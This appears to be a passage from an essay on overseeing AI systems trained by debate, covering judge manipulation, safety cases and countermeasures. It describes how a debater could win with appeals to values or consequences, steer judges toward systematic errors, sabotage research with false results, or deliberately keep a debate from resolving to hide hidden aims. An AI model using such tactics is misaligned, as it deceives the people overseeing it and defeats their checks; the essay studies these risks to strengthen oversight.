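A panel of judges that decides by majority vote does little if the same appeal moves most of them. Requiring a unanimous vote from five judges for any answer that ignores the question could help more. Suppose Bob's appeal sways each judge 80% of the time. If the judges decide independently, he wins 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, of his debates, and training favours answering the question. If they all react alike, he still wins 80%. Unanimity also makes it harder for a genuine fire warning to win, and five judges cost five times as much as one.

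### Somewhere else to report the fire

Much of the case against a ban disappears if debaters have another way to deliver urgent information. Each debater could write the developers a note that is separate from the debate and doesn't affect the debater's reward. In the burning building, Alice would answer "one o'clock" in the debate and write "fire" in her note. Bob would answer "4" and put his plan in his note.

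The judge then need not fear that ruling on the question will suppress something important. But Collman's judge votes for Bob to encourage similar answers in future, and a note that earns no reward would not encourage them. Bob can argue that debaters will have no reason to write good notes without a reward, and that only the judge's vote provides one.

This objection is fair, but developers can reward useful information outside the debate by training the system separately on open questions, such as what they most need to know. A vote for Bob then adds little, so the judge would have to be far surer of the promised benefit before breaking the rule.

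Leaving the notes unrewarded also means that training gives a debater no direct reason to exaggerate in them, whereas a debater who raises an alarm with the judge may be doing it to win. The notes need their own word allowance, because a debater who had to give up part of its argument to write one would learn not to write them. They should also go to someone who can't change the verdict or cancel the debate. Otherwise, a losing debater will start raising false alarms.

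Even with the channel, a system might not write a note when it matters, and a manipulative system could use notes to influence the developers. People would also have to read many notes. But the channel lets developers enforce a ban without giving up warnings, and it takes less effort than asking every judge to recognise the rare good exception.

| Rule | What it blocks | What remains | Main cost |
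|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the judge | Appeals to judges who were unsure whether they count | Arguments for disobeying the instruction | Very low |
| Penalise appeals | Open appeals that an enforcer catches | Disguised appeals and false accusations | Debaters avoid proper arguments about consequences |
| Mediator | Appeals the judge would otherwise read | Appeals that persuade the mediator, and facts that stir sympathy | An extra reader, and some wrong deletions |
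| Fixed answers and assigned sides | A plan in place of an answer | Appeals in support of a permitted answer | Somebody must know the possible answers, and bad questions go uncorrected |
| One small step at a time | Evasion, shifting definitions and long speeches | Short appeals, and wins on irrelevant points | Many rounds, and a poor fit for questions of value |
| Fact-checker | False claims | True but irrelevant claims, which may gain credibility | Extra checks, and errors by the checker |
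| Discard the output | "Vote for me so that people can use this" | "Vote for me to encourage answers like this" | No usable answers from human-judged debates |
| Strict rule-follower | Most appeals to consequences | Arguments that change the judge's principles or role | Ignores real emergencies |
| Advocate for the rules | Some appeals that would narrowly win | Appeals with no persuasive reply | Needs training by a judge who can already resist |
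| Non-human judge | Depends on how developers train it | Human habits it has copied, and unfamiliar appeals | Nobody has a proven method |
| Panel that must be unanimous | Appeals that sway only some judges | Appeals that sway everyone | Several judges, and fewer justified exceptions |
| Unrewarded channel | The excuse that a ban silences warnings | Appeals to the training signal, unless developers reward useful information elsewhere | People must read the notes |

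## What does this mean for overseeing AI debaters?

Developers who train a system by debate will eventually have to argue that it is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a system that learns through debate. All four authors worked at the time for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

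In their scenario, an AI company has a slightly superhuman system do research on AI. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and starts afresh for the next task. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument that it won't rests on four claims.

1. The debaters have learned to play the debate game about as well as they can.
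2. Debaters who play well give correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the system, because debate training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm.

These claims need several assumptions, and a judge who rules on values or stakes affects them differently.

| Assumption | What happens if verdicts follow the judge's values or the stakes |
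|---|---|
| Human judges, or an AI model that simulates them, reliably reward correct answers | It fails |
| Debaters don't hold back strategies that would win | It can hold, but the debaters then find the appeals that work |
| Debaters can't win with false arguments whose flaw nobody can find | It can hold |
| Small changes in the probabilities don't change the result | It can hold |
| A few errors can't do much damage | It can hold, but there may no longer be only a few errors |

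The second claim depends on the judges, because playing well leads to correct answers only if correct answers win. If appeals to values and consequences win instead, the other claims offer little reassurance. Training that continues while the company uses the system will keep rewarding those appeals. The fourth claim relies on the system taking too few bad actions for sabotage. As an invented example, if sabotage would take fifty bad actions and the system gets 1% of its 1,000 actions wrong, developers should expect ten bad actions, which is tolerable. At an error rate of 10%, they should expect a hundred, which is enough for sabotage.

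Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They limit the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding value judgements, because they think moral and emotional bias is probably less common there.

That seems right for a question about how to store data, but less so for safety research. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 proposal and the safety case, has warned that many organisations plan to automate safety research with methods like debate. He added that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work." A debater could use Collman's argument and tell an optimistic judge that rejecting a promising method would delay the work that prevents a catastrophe, which the judge may already half believe.

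### Why predictable errors are worse than random ones

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to average out over training. If a judge picks the wrong answer at random 30% of the time, correct answers still win 70% of debates, and training still favours them. Systematic errors don't average out, because a debater can learn what causes them.

The same difference affects the final check in the safety case. The company holds several debates about the finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes every one. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a false paper 20% of the time. If those errors are independent, about one false paper in 3,000 passes all five of five debates. But if a fifth of false papers contain something that always fools the judge, those papers pass however many debates the company holds.

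Debate formats that narrow an argument down to one small question make this worse, because the debaters influence which question the judge finally sees. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) discuss this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises their argument that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, so judges need to be evaluated on the worst questions a debater can steer them to rather than on their average performance.

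Suppose a judge gets 1% of questions wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of a hundred. If the errors are random, the choice doesn't help, since the judge has a 1% chance of a mistake on each. If the judge always gets the same 1% wrong, the chance that at least one of the hundred is among them is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

A debater who knows the judge well can go straight to a question that the judge will answer based on values. One example might be "Is it wiser to treat an untested chemical as harmful?" Most judges would say yes because of what they value, and the debater could then use that answer to support a false claim that the chemical is toxic.

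### Would a varied jury help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that juries could reduce the danger if the jurors have different weaknesses. Suppose three judges each get 1% of questions wrong, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong on only about 0.03% of questions, and the chance of at least one wrong verdict in a hundred questions falls from 63% for a single judge to about 3%. If all three judges get the same questions wrong, the chance stays at 63%.

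AI judges seem closer to the second case. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models could judge whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three, drawn from the top five judges, was right 89.61% of the time. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. If the errors of three equally good judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3 times that of one judge. This is a third when ρ is 0 and 87% when ρ is 0.8, so extra judges add very little when their errors are highly correlated.

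Jacob Pfau, who also co-wrote the safety case, has a similar worry about automated research. He argues that separate groups of human scientists make different mistakes and criticise each other's work, whereas one model, or a few closely related ones, would make the same subtle mistakes everywhere, with nobody independent to catch them.

The jury experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* fit the theory so far. In panels of identical models, majority voting preserved the errors that most members shared. But the researchers didn't test majority voting by mixed panels of AI judges, the arrangement the calculation above favours.

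Another approach lets a debater occasionally overrule the judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own on a small fraction of questions, say 1%. To keep him consistent, developers save a copy of Bob at the start and ask the copy which answers to replace. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong on any 1% of questions. Bob could use this power on the question about untested chemicals.

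But Bob could also use it against the truth. One commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any single debate may be a tiny fraction of all questions. If fewer than 1% of all questions concern the compound, Bob can overrule the judge on every one of them, and Alice can't win even if she is right. Developers could avoid this by measuring the 1% against only the questions that come up in debates, but they would then have to assume that the judge is right about 99% of those, which is much harder to believe once debaters have learned to steer.

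### When declining to answer is normal

If a system sometimes has good reasons to ignore the question, its developers get little warning when it starts ignoring questions for bad reasons. The safety case has a version of this problem even though it doesn't reward such exceptions. It relies on prover-estimator debate, which returns no answer when small changes in the probabilities would change the result. Buhl and colleagues count this as safe because the method hasn't given a false answer, but they admit it is of little use if this happens often.

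It also helps a manipulative system avoid detection. Suppose developers ask whether a training method is likely to produce hidden aims, and the system would prefer them not to know. It could argue in a way that keeps the debate from reaching an answer, which would look the same as an honest failure to find a stable argument.

Developers can still learn from how often a system fails to answer. Suppose a manipulative system fails to answer in 20% of debates. Developers would need about 15 debates to have an 80% chance of telling that something is wrong if well-behaved systems fail to answer in only 1% of debates, but about 430 if well-behaved systems fail to answer in 15%.

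Including questions that developers already know the system can answer would help. A well-behaved system should almost never decline those, so a refusal becomes informative again, at least if the system can't tell which questions they are. Developers could also require a specific reason from a debater who declines, such as a false assumption in the question. The opponent can dispute a claim like "no dose of the compound kills locusts", whereas "this question isn't worth answering" mostly appeals to the judge's values.

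### Questions of fact and questions about what to do

On a factual question, banning appeals to values and to the verdict's consequences does little harm, provided debaters can report emergencies elsewhere, because such appeals wouldn't help the judge find the answer. The judge still needs some discretion under the ban. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on correctness, but also to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. The judge decided what counted as advanced, so debaters could still argue about something besides the mathematics.

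A judge can't decide whether farmers should be allowed to spray near schools if the rules ban all talk of values. Developers want the verdict on such a question to reflect values, but they have to choose whose. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists "plural and contested values" and biased judgement as separate obstacles to human supervision, and the two need different remedies. Better information or a more careful judge can correct a bias. But two careful judges who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many lost harvests would be as bad as one child's illness, and it isn't clear that either has made an error.

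Much of the research on judges sets this difficulty aside. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a set of research priorities, lists "moral blind spots" among the causes of systematic error, but assumes that whatever the judge is rating has a true quality that somebody could in theory know. For the spraying question, people would have to agree on what a correct answer is before anyone could measure a judge's errors.

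Developers can therefore divide the question. One debate could settle how many children would fall ill, and another how much of the crop would be lost. A strict ban would apply to the arguments in both debates. People whose values ought to count, such as the elected officials responsible for schools and farms, could then decide what to do. If developers hold a debate about the decision itself, they can still exclude arguments about how the verdict would train future systems, since those are irrelevant to whether to spray.

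Dividing the question is harder in safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents doing this research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. Such an assessment estimates how likely it is that the next system isn't scheming. Although that sounds factual, a forum version of the paper explains that producing the estimate involves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A hopeful judge may read ambiguous results as reassuring even if no debater has appealed to hope, so banning such appeals would remove only part of the problem.

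### What researchers have tested since 2018

In their original paper, Irving and colleagues asked for experiments with biased judges and on questions of value. Researchers have since done a fair amount of work on bias, testing people who distrust mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with false beliefs about technology. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested how manipulative styles affect people judging detective stories. The questions in all these studies had known answers, so the researchers could measure how far the judges went wrong.

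Researchers have studied moral questions much less. Carro and colleagues held debates on them, but the judge was an AI model, and without an answer key they couldn't tell whether debate had improved the model's judgement.

Work on factual questions also has gaps. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only one requirement of the safety case: that debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal where someone can check the answers. UK AISI wants researchers to try prover-estimator debate with human participants and to find out whether cross-examination helps as much as the early OpenAI experiments suggested.

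### Checks an overseer can run now

**Overseers could log and count the appeals.** Michael and colleagues partly did this in their 2023 experiment by labelling the causes of judges' mistakes. One label covered judges persuaded by rhetoric and style, which was equally common in debates and consultancies. Judges missed a clear argument by the honest debater two to five times as often. But an overseer needs narrower labels that separate appeals to the verdict's consequences, appeals to the judge's values, and proper arguments about consequences. An AI model could apply the labels while people check a sample.

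The overseer should also record how often each kind of appeal wins and whether debaters use it more as training continues. No one seems to have tracked this in a published training run.

Michael and colleagues also found that some judges changed their minds and immediately ended the debate. They suggest requiring at least one more round after a judge changes their mind, which would give the opponent time to answer a moving appeal.

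**Overseers could compare verdicts with the stakes shown and hidden.** Gupta and colleagues did this with AI judges rating safety, but apparently nobody has done it with debates. An overseer could replace each appeal in finished transcripts with a neutral passage of the same length, then give the original and edited versions to different judges. Suppose that in 200 debates, the side making the appeal wins 12 only when the appeal is present and 3 only when it is removed. If the appeal had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time.

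The overseer could also test Collman's argument by telling some judges that their verdicts will train the debaters and telling others that they won't. If only the first group votes for plans that ignore the question, the training signal is the reason.

**Some debate questions should have known answers.** Researchers already include such questions routinely. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the answer key showed that accuracy was falling while the judge's approval rose. Elasky and colleagues also recommend two checks before using debate verdicts as rewards on a new type of question. The critic should be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge should verify what the critic says.

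Buhl and colleagues warn, though, that testing judges on mathematics problems with known answers may reveal little about how they handle a debate over pesticides. Old disputes that later evidence settled, such as whether a chemical that once alarmed people was harmless, might be a closer match. The judges would have to be people or models that don't already know the outcome.

Tests that use ordinary questions also miss the ones that debaters have learned to steer towards. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a partial solution, since developers can always see which questions trained debaters put to the judge. They could sample these questions late in training and have a team of experts spend days on each, instead of the few minutes a judge usually gets. If the experts disagree with the judge much more often on these questions than on ordinary ones, the debaters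 have probably found a weakness.
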